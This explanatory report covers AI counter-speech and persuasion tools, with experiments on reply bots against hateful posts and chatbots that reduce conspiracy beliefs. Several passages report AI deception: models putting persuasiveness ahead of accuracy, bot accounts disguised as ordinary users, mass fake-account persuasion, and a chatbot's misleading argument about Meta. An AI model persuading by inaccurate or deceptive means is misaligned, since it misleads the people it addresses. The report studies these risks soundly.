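# AI systems for counter-speech and persuasion online: neutrality between groups and the risk of manipulation

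## What is counter-speech, and what could AI add to it?

Counter-speech is a direct response to hateful or harmful speech that tries to undermine it without removing it. On social media it is usually a reply that corrects a post, objects to its tone or supports the people under attack. Volunteers have written such replies for years, some in large groups such as Sweden's #jagärhär ("I am here"). AI systems can now write them too. Researchers, civil-society groups and platforms have proposed or built systems that suggest or post replies, talk with people who hold false beliefs, or draft corrections to misleading posts.

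This invented exchange shows the parts of counter-speech. A local newspaper reports online that a refugee hostel will open in the town. Martin comments that refugees are vermin, and that burglaries doubled in the next town after it took some in. Jonas, who lives nearby, replies that the next town's police figures show no rise, and that some of the people Martin is talking about can read his comment. Leyla, who came to the town as a refugee, reads both comments, as do two hundred other people who write nothing.

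Martin's remark about vermin is hate speech, an attack on people because of their actual or perceived membership in a group. In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations uses the term for any communication, including cartoons, memes and gestures, that attacks or demeans people for their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. It excludes remarks about states, religious leaders or tenets of faith, so a comment that Muslims are vermin would count but a comment that Islam is false would not. This is a working definition with no legal force. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, but it prohibits advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

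Martin's claim about burglaries is different because it is false. It is misinformation if he believes it and disinformation if he made it up to do harm, in the terms that the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* takes from UNESCO. Hate and falsehood often appear together. *Tending to the Digital Commons* (Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch, 2025), a report for the Toda Peace Institute, cites an analysis of nearly nine million tweets in which users who linked to low-quality news often also used toxic language.

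### Whom a reply is for

Jonas's reply has three audiences, and success would mean something different for each.

Counter-speech that succeeds with Martin, the comment's author, could lead him to delete the comment, write fewer like it, or think differently about refugees. Researchers can count deletions and later posts, but a change of mind is harder to see. Deleting the comment doesn't prove that he changed his mind, because he might do it only out of fear for his job.

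Obermaier, Schmid and Rieger (2023), in *Too civil to care?*, note that targets like Leyla tend to read onlookers' silence as agreement with the attack. A reply that doesn't persuade Martin may still show her that some people in town disagree with him, and she may stay in a discussion she would otherwise have left. But the reply may also seem like a shallow gesture to her, or provoke Martin into something worse.

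The two hundred silent readers are bystanders: users who see a harmful post but are neither its author nor its target. A reply succeeds with them if they do not take Martin's view as the norm, or if a few of them speak up as well. In more than 50 interviews by the Dangerous Speech Project, a US research organisation, almost all counterspeakers wanted to reach the audience, not the person spreading the harmful speech. Cosola, Paciello and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond automation*, reviewed 45 studies of AI-generated counter-speech and found that almost all of them assume the aim is to change the hater, even though several results suggest that the main effect may be on bystanders. A study that counts only Martin's deletions could miss the effect Jonas wanted to have on the other readers.

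### Why people reply, and why most do not

The usual alternative to counter-speech is removal, and the main argument against removal is freedom of expression. Much hateful content is also lawful, so a platform may have no duty to take it down. Moderators are few and act only after a post has gone up. According to Cosola and colleagues, deleting content and banning users tends to spread hatred to less regulated platforms. Bethencourt and colleagues add that nobody can answer a deleted post, so nobody sees what a decent answer looks like. For such reasons, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, call counter-speech a promising alternative to moderation and bans.

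Counter-speech cannot fully replace removal. European Union law gives platforms one hour to take down terrorist content after an authority orders it, and nobody proposes answering such material with counter-speech instead. Counter-speech also moves work from companies to users, often to those least able to take it on. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, observe that members of the groups most often attacked are also among those most likely to write counter-speech, and that doing so causes them some emotional strain.

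Most people who see hate speech online do not intervene. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) and the most thorough account of the field, cites a German survey in which only 25% of those who had seen hate speech had also intervened (Schmid, Obermaier and Rieger, 2024, *Who cares?*). *Empowerment Is Key?* (Obermaier, Schmid and Rieger, 2025) reports that 672 of 2,691 German respondents had addressed incivility online, a similar share that may come from the same survey.

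Obermaier and colleagues collect the reasons why bystanders do not reply. When many people are watching, each assumes that somebody else will speak. Some do not recognise a sly joke as an attack. Others expect that a reply will achieve nothing, or that Martin and his friends will turn on them next. Many do not know what to say or lack the time to work it out.

Better tools could help with some of this, but silence can also be deliberate. Schmid, Kümpel and Rieger (2024), in *Social Media Users' Motives for (Not) Engaging With Hate Speech*, surveyed 4,020 adult social media users in Germany and found that those who ignore hate speech do so mainly to protect themselves and others from harm. Someone who stays quiet to avoid giving Martin more attention will not reply just because software offers to write the response.

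### Five roles for AI

Most of the systems now under discussion run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that can write and converse because it was trained on very large amounts of text. It learns to predict which words come next, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and patterns of argument. Its operator steers it with written instructions, so the same model can produce a courteous correction or an insult.

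The most cautious use of AI is as a drafting aid. Bethencourt and colleagues describe one such tool, Normsy.ai, from the nonprofit Civic Health Project. It scans X in the background while a user scrolls, scores posts for toxicity, shows the user some that might deserve an answer, and offers draft replies. Jonas would still decide whether to answer Martin, and could rewrite the draft before posting it.

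A reply bot is an account that publishes replies written by software, with or without human review, so it does not need Jonas. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a bot called Respond2Racism replied to tweets that carried anti-Asian hashtags, always with the same video about Asian frontline workers and the effects of hate. An LLM can write a contextualized reply, meaning one made for a particular post, thread or user, so Martin would hear about burglaries in the next town rather than hatred in general.

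In an invited conversation, a person goes to a chatbot, describes a belief and lets the chatbot argue against it. The main example is DebunkBot, which does this with conspiracy theories. A claim check on request is shorter. For example, one of the two hundred readers doubts Martin's burglary figure and asks an AI assistant whether it is true. X has had its own assistant, Grok, since 2023.

The last role for AI is to write corrections that humans then rate. In X's Community Notes system, users write and rate notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Software accounts called AI note writers are also allowed to propose notes. Their obvious appeal is that they could respond faster, since the first note on a post typically arrives after about 15 hours, when most of the resharing is over.

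| Role | Who starts the exchange | Did the person addressed choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | A human user, often after the software has flagged a post | No, but a human decided to send the reply |
| Reply bot | The software, under its operator's rules | No |
| Invited conversation | The person who holds the belief | Yes |
| Claim check on request | A reader with a question | The reader did; the post's author did not |
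| Rated correction | The note-writing software, with human raters deciding what appears | No, neither the author nor later readers |

A chatbot that people must choose to talk to will reach fewer of them than a bot that replies uninvited. Martin is unlikely to look for a chatbot that will argue with him about refugees, so he would probably never have that conversation. A reply bot could find him within seconds, but he wouldn't have chosen to talk to it and would have good reason to ask who had sent it. Rieger and Haim also consider AI that mediates between people with opposing views, but they think the drafting aid is the most promising, because the person who posts the reply still takes responsibility for it and means it. They judge that the promise of fully automated counter-speech so far exceeds the evidence for it.

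### Who proposes these uses, and why

The bidt report of May 2026 grew out of a workshop in Munich in early 2025 with 18 academic experts and four practitioners from counter-speech organisations and the technology industry. The report divides counter-speech into four phases and examines what AI could do in each.

In the detection phase, someone has to notice a post and recognise it as hate speech. Software can go through far more posts than a person can, and an LLM can explain what is hostile in a coded remark. But detectors learn from posts that people have labelled, often by majority vote, so an attack that only the targeted minority would understand can drop out of the data. Existing detectors also classify Black American speech as offensive more often than White American speech.

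The next step is deciding to act, which a browser extension might support by showing encouraging prompts or examples of replies that helped. Obermaier and colleagues concede that people have to install the extension first, so it may mostly reach those already willing to act.

Implementation is writing and posting the reply. A common obstacle is the time it takes to write something convincing, most of which an LLM saves. Because people rate AI-written text as less empathic than human text, the authors suggest that software could help with facts and patiently point out contradictions, while humans offer sympathy and solidarity.

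In the last phase, the aftermath, Jonas may face many angry strangers. Filters can hide abusive replies from him, and software could help him document harassment for a complaint. His attackers could use similar software to send him large numbers of insults.

The authors reach three conclusions. First, AI could significantly support counter-speech and the people who engage in it, in every phase. Second, this requires high-quality training data, valid and reliable models optimised for accurate responses, and access to conversations as they happen. Third, using AI carries serious immediate and long-term risks, only some of which better engineering could reduce. For example, a more capable model will not necessarily help if readers find a reply canned or manipulative. The authors acknowledge that much of this is informed judgement rather than measurement, because only a handful of studies had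 begun to test how actual users respond to AI-generated messages.

The Toda report of October 2025 comes from the field of peacebuilding and grew out of a class at the University of Notre Dame in autumn 2022, where students gave a chatbot examples of hateful comments and got usable replies within seconds. Bethencourt and colleagues blame the platforms' business model, which rewards posts that stir emotion, and they see moderation as a constant attempt to catch up. They consider counter-speech tools the most promising application of AI against online hate, and researchers at their university are building training data for them. This is a strong claim, because by their own account the tools were not yet widely used and still handled nuance badly.

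They want developers to work with mediators and conflict-resolution experts, and to build detectors that explain their classifications. They also want platforms to adopt simple measures now, such as automatic stock warnings under toxic posts. Obermaier and colleagues, who are warier of automation, advise civil society to use AI to support human engagement, not replace it, because unsupervised systems make errors and may weaken people's sense that they should step in themselves.

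### How to read the experiments

Settling disagreements of this kind calls for experiments. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who receives the treatment, such as a reply from a bot. The treated and untreated groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment. In a preregistered experiment, researchers also record their hypotheses and analysis methods before they see the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. A field experiment randomizes people in their ordinary setting, usually a live platform. Cosola and colleagues found only a few field experiments; many other studies scored the generated text with automatic measures or asked hired raters to judge it.

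Studies often report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40% of authors delete their posts after a reply and 30% do so without one, the effect is 10 percentage points, although the deletion rate is a third higher.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of five points. Readers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but not to judge whether a five-point shift matters.

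### Two problems that better replies would not solve

Even if the replies work, people in opposed groups would still have to accept the system that writes them, and they disagree about what it should answer. The political scientist Richard Traunmüller and colleagues, whose international study appears in the University of Mannheim's *Online hate speech*, found strong public support for regulating online hate, but people's views of what counts as hate often varied with their own standpoint. If the software picks out Martin's comment but passes over an insult to him, he will think it is biased. Acceptance therefore depends on perceived neutrality, which is how far members of a group believe that a system does not favour their opponents, whatever its actual output. If Martin's friends think that the hostel's supporters run the bot, correct burglary figures may do little to persuade them. Rieger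 and Haim ask at a minimum for disclosure of AI authorship and equal treatment across social groups, but equal treatment could mean several incompatible things.

The other problem is deception. A model that can find the argument most likely to soften Martin's view of refugees can also find the one most likely to turn his neighbours against refugees, and it can make either case from a thousand fake accounts posing as local people. Obermaier and colleagues want developers to eliminate models' tendency to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. A model that has learned to do this may answer Martin's false figure with another false figure, even when its operator means well.

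## How do AI systems write replies to hateful posts, and do the replies work?

A reply bot needs rules for finding hateful posts, deciding which ones to answer, choosing a line of argument, and writing and publishing the reply. Its operator then has to find out whether the reply changed anything. LLMs now write fluent replies, but the evidence that these replies change what hateful users do is much weaker. In the most detailed field experiment, stock messages worked better than messages an LLM wrote for each post.

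### The steps of a reply bot

The simplest way to find hateful posts is to search for words. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, searched X for terms ranging from ethnic slurs to everyday words such as "islam", "terror" and "parasite". Such a search also returns news and jokes, so the researchers read the results and kept only the posts they judged hateful. They note that software could do this sorting, but they wanted a human check to protect the people in the experiment.

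The alternative is to score every post. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, used Google's Perspective API, which rates text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They kept Reddit comments that scored at least 0.5. Martin's remark about vermin would probably score that high, but so would ordinary swearing. Most of the comments they collected were obscene or insulting rather than attacks on a group. Both methods make mistakes, which can affect some groups more than others.

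A second filter removes some authors. Bär and colleagues left out organisations, probable bots and anyone who had posted fewer than five times in the past week, and they answered only original posts. These rules made the results easier to measure. An operator outside a study would also have to consider whether a reply would draw more attention to a post that few people had seen.

The bot then needs a strategy, and Obermaier and colleagues sort replies into five types. A reply to Martin could appeal to his empathy by reminding him that refugees can read what he wrote, or to his reason by giving him the police figures. It could also remind him of the norms of civil conversation, punish him with mockery, or ignore him and support Leyla. They conclude from earlier research that appeals to empathy, reason and norms reduce hateful content, and that punishment works less well. Many experiments also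 use warnings of consequences, such as telling Martin that his employer or his family may see the comment. A reply can also use perspective-taking, which is related to empathy, by asking him to imagine the other person's position, for example by recalling a time when strangers attacked him online.

The operator gives an LLM the hateful post and instructions for writing the reply. Bär and colleagues' instructions described a social media user committed to countering hate speech, defined the strategy, and limited the reply to two or three short sentences without hashtags or emojis. Before writing, the model had to work out why the post was harmful, what context mattered and how the people under attack might feel. For warnings, it had to replace the last of these with what the post's author might suffer personally and professionally.

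People may then review the reply before it is posted. Bär and colleagues, for example, checked the tone of every reply by hand. Someone must also choose which account will post the reply. Bär and colleagues used accounts that were at least three months old, had unisex English names, and shared pictures of sunsets and posts from NASA so that they would pass for ordinary users, which raises a separate ethical problem.

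Last, an operator can measure the results by counting deletions, later hateful posts, or the original post's likes and views, or by asking readers what they think of the reply.

### What more context does to a reply

Suppose Martin posts a toxic comment in a discussion about a hostel, after a month of complaining about rents. An LLM given only the comment has no information about the discussion or his earlier complaints. Cima and colleagues tested whether providing this context helps. They treat the reply as the output of a function G(m, C), where m is the toxic message and C is any other information the generator receives. Earlier systems mostly left C empty.

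The researchers gave the model context in four ways. The thread version received up to two messages that came before the toxic one. The user-history version received ten earlier Reddit comments by the toxic message's author. The summary version received a short profile of the author's style, vocabulary and interests, written by an LLM from twenty earlier comments. For the community version, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 7,500 comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit, to help it pick up how people talk there. They also fine-tuned versions on two existing collections of counter-speech.

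Combining these elements gave 36 configurations, and each answered the same 128 toxic comments. The underlying model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. Cima and colleagues scored all the replies automatically and picked seven configurations for human judgement. These were the unmodified model and the best and worst scorers from each of three groups, which used information about the setting, the user, or both. Almost 4,800 crowd workers then rated typical replies on five-point scales. Roughly half saw only the toxic comment and the reply, and the rest also saw the context.

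The best-performing version was one of the simplest, the unmodified model with the thread and the author's ten earlier comments added to its prompt. Raters who saw no context found its replies more adequate than those of the unmodified model alone, and more likely to persuade the author to return in a civil tone. Among raters who did see the context, the version given only the thread scored significantly higher on persuading the author, but most other gains were small enough to be due to chance.

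The four remaining configurations were all fine-tuned, and raters scored all four below the plain model on nearly every measure except sounding human. One of them received the same thread and user history as the winner, so the extra information cannot explain why it did worse. Cima and colleagues found no sign of an attempt to moderate, such as a request to the author or an appeal to a norm, in 91% of its replies. They found such an attempt in every reply from the winner. Fine-tuning had taught the model to sound like another participant in the argument. 9% of its replies were toxic, which is less surprising given that about a fifth of the Reddit training pairs were toxic. A filter for toxic language would catch those replies but miss the much larger number that were polite and made no attempt to moderate.

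User summaries did badly because adding them to the unmodified model led to cut-off text in over half of cases. Human raters did not evaluate any version that used summaries.

The automatic scores, which compare texts by measures such as shared words, produced a ranking of the configurations that was almost unrelated to that of raters who saw no context, and partly the reverse of that of raters who did. A team that chose its model by those scores could easily release one that people rated among the worst. Personalisation also requires enough of a user's past writing to build a profile. Cima and colleagues had to discard more than half of the 292 toxic comments that otherwise qualified because the people who posted them had written too little.

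The ratings need careful interpretation because individual raters agreed poorly about which replies were better and were guessing how a reply would affect someone else. They also rated the best configurations as the most artificial. About 90% of the replies from models without fine-tuning contained at least one standard moderation phrase, and Cima and colleagues infer that raters rewarded replies for sounding recognisably like a moderator. The person who wrote the hateful post might like that style less than the raters did.

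### Earlier field experiments

Experiments on live platforms began before LLMs could write the replies. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Kevin Munger (2017) used Twitter accounts that differed in apparent race and number of followers to rebuke white men who had harassed others with racist language. The clear reduction in racist language came after rebukes from accounts that appeared to belong to white people with many followers, so the sender's identity mattered even when the words stayed the same.

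In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages to receive a reply that appealed to empathy, warned of consequences or used humour, or to receive no reply. Replies appealing to empathy increased deletions of xenophobic posts by about 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new ones over four weeks by about 0.1 standard deviations. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

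In the same year, Michał Bilewicz and colleagues published an experiment with a bot on Reddit. As Obermaier and colleagues describe it, the bot watched the forums r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk and answered personal attacks with disapproval, an appeal to social norms or a reminder of the other person's feelings. The share of verbal aggression fell.

In an early field test of LLM replies in Poland, Jakub Podolak and colleagues posted 753 automatic replies under tweets hostile to Ukrainian refugees (*LLM Generated Responses to Mitigate the Impact of Hate Speech*, first released in 2023). Engagement with the tweets fell, by over 20% for tweets with at least ten views. This is evidence that a reply can slow the spread of a post. The study doesn't show whether the posters regretted their tweets, because the researchers did not measure their later conduct.

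Perspective-taking has the most recent support. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested three forms of perspective-taking and plain disapproval in a randomized experiment on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic Twitter messages. Perspective-taking led more senders to delete the message, lowered the share of xenophobic messages they sent over the next four weeks, and reduced how much other users amplified the original. Disapproval had weaker effects. Asking senders to compare their own experience of being attacked online with what they had just done may have worked best, but the differences between the three forms of perspective-taking were not statistically significant.

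These results gave good reason to expect that an LLM could do even better, because it could write the kind of empathetic reply that had worked before and tailor it to each post.

### LLM replies against stock replies on X

Bär and colleagues tested that expectation in a preregistered study. On weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024, they recruited 2,778 X users who had just posted something hateful. They later excluded 99 whose accounts X had suspended or who had changed their privacy settings, and 15 who opted out after learning of the study, leaving 2,664. The Civic Health Project, the nonprofit behind the drafting tool Normsy.ai, partly funded the study.

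The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. Four groups received a single public reply: a stock appeal to empathy, a stock warning, an LLM appeal to empathy or an LLM warning. The control group received no reply. The researchers picked each stock reply at random from five prepared texts, modelled on those of Hangartner and colleagues. The LLM was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, then one of the best open models.

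After two weeks the researchers checked whether each user had deleted the post. They also collected up to 100 of the user's latest posts from those two weeks, and used a classifier to count the hateful ones and Perspective to compare average toxicity before and after. The groups' raw averages were as follows.

| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in average toxicity |
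|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| LLM empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| LLM warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Some of these differences arise from which users happened to be in each group. To correct for that, Bär and colleagues fitted a linear regression, y = α + θt + βx + ε. Here y is the outcome, t is 1 for users who received the reply and 0 for those who did not, and x is what the researchers already knew about each user, such as followers, account age and earlier hateful posts. The coefficient θ is the estimated effect of the reply. Its p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the reply did nothing, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

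Only stock warnings worked. Users who received one posted 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group over the two weeks (p = 0.022), or about 11% fewer. Empathetic replies had the opposite of the intended effect, lowering the deletion rate relative to the control group by 2.89 percentage points when an LLM wrote them (p = 0.0345) and by 2.62 points when they were stock messages (p = 0.055). No type of reply had a significant effect on toxicity compared with not replying.

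The LLM also did worse than the stock messages in two comparisons. Users who received an LLM warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a stock warning (p = 0.032). Empathetic replies from the LLM raised toxicity by 2.80 percentage points compared with stock empathetic replies (p = 0.048). Deletion rates did not differ significantly between LLM and stock replies.

### How far to trust the result

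The main analysis contains eighteen tests: four replies compared with the control group on three outcomes, and two comparisons of LLM with stock replies on the same three. If nothing had any effect, about one of the eighteen would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Four did, which is more than chance would usually produce, but all four p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05. Bär and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. The strictest common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below about 0.003, and none of the results meets that threshold.

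The four results are also not independent of each other. If the stock-warning group happened to contain slightly calmer people, that chance difference alone would make stock warnings look good against the control group and LLM warnings look bad against stock warnings. Likewise, both empathy results on deletion depend on the control group's deletion rate of 7.13%. With roughly 530 users in each group, about 38 people in the control group deleted a post, compared with about 20 in the LLM empathy group. A difference of about 18 people is weak evidence for a theory of why machine empathy provokes resistance.

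An additional analysis of X Premium subscribers, whose posts the platform boosts, points the same way. Bär and colleagues found that empathetic LLM replies were followed by significantly more hateful posts among subscribers than among other users (p = 0.012). But once the regression allowed subscribers to react differently from other users, the gap between LLM-written and stock warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

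So the experiment gives stronger evidence that these LLM replies failed to help than that they backfired. Compared with no reply, the only significant harm from an LLM reply was the drop in deletions. In the regression, both kinds of LLM reply did slightly better than no reply on later hateful posts, but the differences were not significant.

It's also unclear which feature of the LLM replies was at fault. People wrote the stock warnings, which dealt almost entirely with the author's own interests (job prospects, family, a permanent record online). As the instructions required, the LLM warnings first named the offence and explained how it harmed others. They mentioned reputation only afterwards. An author could therefore read the stock warning as advice but the LLM warning as a scolding. No group received contextualized replies written by a human or stock replies written by an LLM, so the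 experiment cannot separate the effects of context, LLM authorship and scolding.

Tailoring a reply to a post's context can also make a misjudgement more visible. One post in the study called Joe Biden a Nazi, an insult to a politician that would hardly count as hate speech under the United Nations' definition. The LLM's reply invoked the millions of people who suffered under the Nazis. A stock message about choosing kind words would have been just as misplaced, but it would have given the post's author less to ridicule.

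Bär and colleagues suggest that changes at X may explain why empathy failed when it had worked for Hangartner and colleagues. The platform had reportedly become more hostile since the earlier experiments, and users may expect fewer repercussions for abuse. This could account for the weak results overall, but not for why LLM replies did worse than stock replies, since both were posted on the same platform in the same weeks.

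The researchers suggest that the backlash occurred because users realised a machine had written the replies. People often react badly to empathy once they know that software produced it, and readers are more likely to spot LLM text when it is tailored. The users may have felt deceived. Obermaier and colleagues repeat this explanation almost as a finding, writing that replies which seemed inauthentic provoked the backlash. But it remains a guess, because nobody in the experiment asked the users what they had noticed.

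Some evidence counts against it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, who read messages about public policy issues such as paying student athletes. The messages persuaded equally well whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. The raters in Cima and colleagues' study even preferred the replies that seemed most artificial to them. However, neither group had just been told off in public by a stranger, as Martin had.

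The age of the model matters less than it may seem. An LLM from late 2026 would write a less formulaic reply than Llama 3 did. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality, but both models are now far behind. A newer model could help a good deal if the people who wrote the hateful posts objected to canned phrases, but better prose would change little if they disliked being corrected by an unknown account.

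At least one later field experiment uses newer methods on X. *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, by Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, describes a system in which several AI agents revise prompts over many rounds to make replies more persuasive, more emotionally engaging and easier to share. The system detects English-language posts with pro-Russian narratives in near real time and replies to a random selection of them. The researchers track likes, reposts and views. They wrote their conference abstract while the experiment was still running, so it contains no results. The experiment will also answer a narrower question than Bär and colleagues asked, since a post can spread less even if its author doesn't change.

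### What bystanders make of a bot

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the silent readers of a bot's replies to hateful posts. The researchers built a copy of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and a bot called Civilbot, whose username carried a tag marking it as the platform's own. The 52 participants, aged 18 to 27 and mostly university students, followed sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually said nothing.

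Each participant chose eight questions from a pool of 27. Under each question, they read a few neutral answers, then a hateful post about a group such as nurses or Koreans, and then Civilbot's reply, written by GPT-5. Each of the eight replies used a different combination of form (question or statement), tone (friendly or sharp) and appeal (to reasoning or to feeling). Two of the researchers checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that did not fit its assigned combination. Participants answered questions before and after each reply and gave interviews at the end.

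On a five-point scale, participants rated Civilbot's credibility at 3.33, their overall agreement with it at 3.31, and the strength of its reasons at only 2.84. In the interviews, many called its arguments shallow or formulaic, and some said it had missed the point of the post. Replies that appealed to reasoning were rated higher than those that appealed to feeling, on both argument quality and acceptance (p < 0.001 for each). The advantage in quality appeared when the tone was friendly and largely disappeared when it was sharp. Some participants were unmoved by expressions of solidarity, and one said that a robot's declaration of support "changes nothing". This fits Obermaier and colleagues' advice to leave sympathy to humans.

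Although participants approved of Civilbot, their confidence in answering hate and their willingness to join in rose only slightly after they read its replies, and none of the three choices of style made a significant difference to either. The interviews suggest that the averages moved so little because people reacted in opposite ways. Some participants found an argument in the bot's reply that they could build on. Others felt relieved of the duty to answer and wanted only to press "like", so a bot that answers well could still leave fewer people answering. When the reply was poor, some lost confidence, reasoning that if an AI couldn't handle the topic they had no chance, while others were annoyed enough to write something better.

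Participants also opposed having the bot reply to everything. They thought extreme abuse should just be removed, and that a reply to a mild or ignorant remark could feel like an attack on its author. Several wanted the bot to reply only to hateful posts that many people were already reading.

The study is small and measures intentions rather than behavior. The participants already opposed hate speech, so it cannot show how a reader who half agrees with Martin would react. It also had no group that read the hateful posts without a reply, or with the same reply under a human name. The small rise in willingness to speak may therefore be partly due to the posts themselves, or to answering the same questions twice.

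### Why readers and authors can disagree

Cima and colleagues found that a little context made replies look more persuasive, whereas in the experiment on X, contextualized warnings did worse than stock ones. The two results are compatible because they come from different models, platforms and kinds of post, and above all from different people answering different questions.

Crowd workers who rate replies to hateful comments have no stake in the exchange. They are asked whether a reply would bring someone else back to civil conversation, and they may well give high marks to one that identifies exactly what was wrong with the comment. For the person who posted the comment, that same precision is an accusation in front of his followers. He can delete the comment, which looks like an admission, or leave it up and defend himself. A vague message about the permanence of online records gives him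 less to argue with and lets him stop quietly.

The measures also capture different effects. Stock warnings may have reduced hateful posts because some users began to worry about their jobs, without changing their views of anybody. A rater looking for persuasion has no reason to value that. Conversely, an author who finds a reply fair may have moved on and never delete the old post. Bär and colleagues point to the well-known gap between what people say in surveys they would do and what they actually do. Third-party ratings are even further removed from behaviour, since the rater predicts what a stranger would do.

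Ratings are a better measure for bystanders, because their impression of a reply is part of what it is meant to influence. The same sentence from a bot could help the two hundred silent readers and irritate Martin. None of the field experiments described here both followed the people who wrote the hateful posts and asked bystanders what they thought of the reply.

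## Can a conversation with an AI change an entrenched belief?

The replies in the field experiments were short and unsolicited. A chatbot that someone agrees to talk to has a better opportunity to persuade, because the person explains what they believe and the chatbot has several turns to answer. Researchers have tested such conversations mainly on conspiracy theories, which explain important events as the secret work of powerful plotters. Many psychologists regarded these beliefs as almost immune to evidence, arguing that people hold them to satisfy needs such as certainty or control and can treat any counterevidence as part of the plot.

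In experiments, paid volunteers who discussed an entrenched belief with an AI for a few minutes became less sure of it, and in one study the change lasted two months. Getting people who hold such beliefs to join the conversation without pay is a harder problem.

### The DebunkBot procedure

The method behind DebunkBot comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

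Suppose Martin believes that the police are hiding burglaries by refugees. He describes the theory in his own words, then the evidence that convinces him, perhaps a neighbour's break-in that the newspaper never reported. An LLM condenses his account into a short statement, and he rates his confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers keep only people who describe a conspiracy theory and rate it at 50 or above.

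The researchers then randomly assign Martin to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the model receives his reasons and rating and is instructed to persuade him, in simple language, that the theory is unsupported. It starts by arguing against his evidence, and the conversation lasts three rounds. In the control group, he has a similar conversation about an unrelated topic. Either way, he then rates the same statement again. Costello and colleagues told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

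The study needs a control group because it only includes people who gave a high rating at the start, and some of them would have given a lower one on another day. Their second ratings will tend to be lower even if nobody has persuaded them, an effect called regression to the mean.

### What the first experiments found

The two main experiments covered 2,190 American believers, who talked with GPT-4 Turbo for an average of 8.4 minutes. In the first, confidence fell by 21% of its starting level in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points.

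After the conversation, 27% of the treatment group in the first experiment no longer endorsed their theory (they rated it below 50), compared with 2% of the control group. The rest of the treatment group still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false, though many were less sure.

Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment to rate their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

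Conversations with the AI reduced belief in political conspiracy theories as well as in long-standing ones such as those about the Kennedy assassination. Among people who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, confidence fell by 10.6 points. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in theories that were not discussed. But the effect was weaker on the most entrenched beliefs. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, confidence fell by 5.8 points, less than half the average.

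### Prejudice, breaking news and election rumours

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed their beliefs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another talked to the model about working from home, and a third only read a notice saying that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

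Confidence fell 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the group that discussed working from home, and 9.3 points more than in the group that read the notice. The notice made clear what the researchers thought of the belief, so if people had been lowering their ratings only to please the researchers, it should have worked about as well as the conversation.

The conversation had a much more limited effect on attitudes to Jews. Participants rated how favourably they saw Jews from 0 to 100, and across the whole sample the conversation made no significant difference. Among the 266 people whose initial rating was below 50, it raised the rating by 7.3 points compared with the control conversation. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on initial attitude, which makes this result more credible than a pattern spotted afterwards.

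About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the immediate change remained, both in belief and in attitudes among those who had started unfavourable. When they compared the groups as originally assigned, the difference in belief was still significant but the difference in attitudes was not, so the lasting effect on prejudice is uncertain.

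David Rand, one of the researchers, described one of these conversations to The Wall Street Journal. A participant claimed that Jews control the media, and the chatbot listed large media companies that Jews did not own. When the participant pointed to Meta, the chatbot answered that institutional investors and a board controlled the company, not only its Jewish founder, Mark Zuckerberg. The participant's confidence fell from 89 to 20. But the answer about Meta was misleading, since Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through a special class of shares, so even a large change in belief does not prove that every argument behind it was sound.

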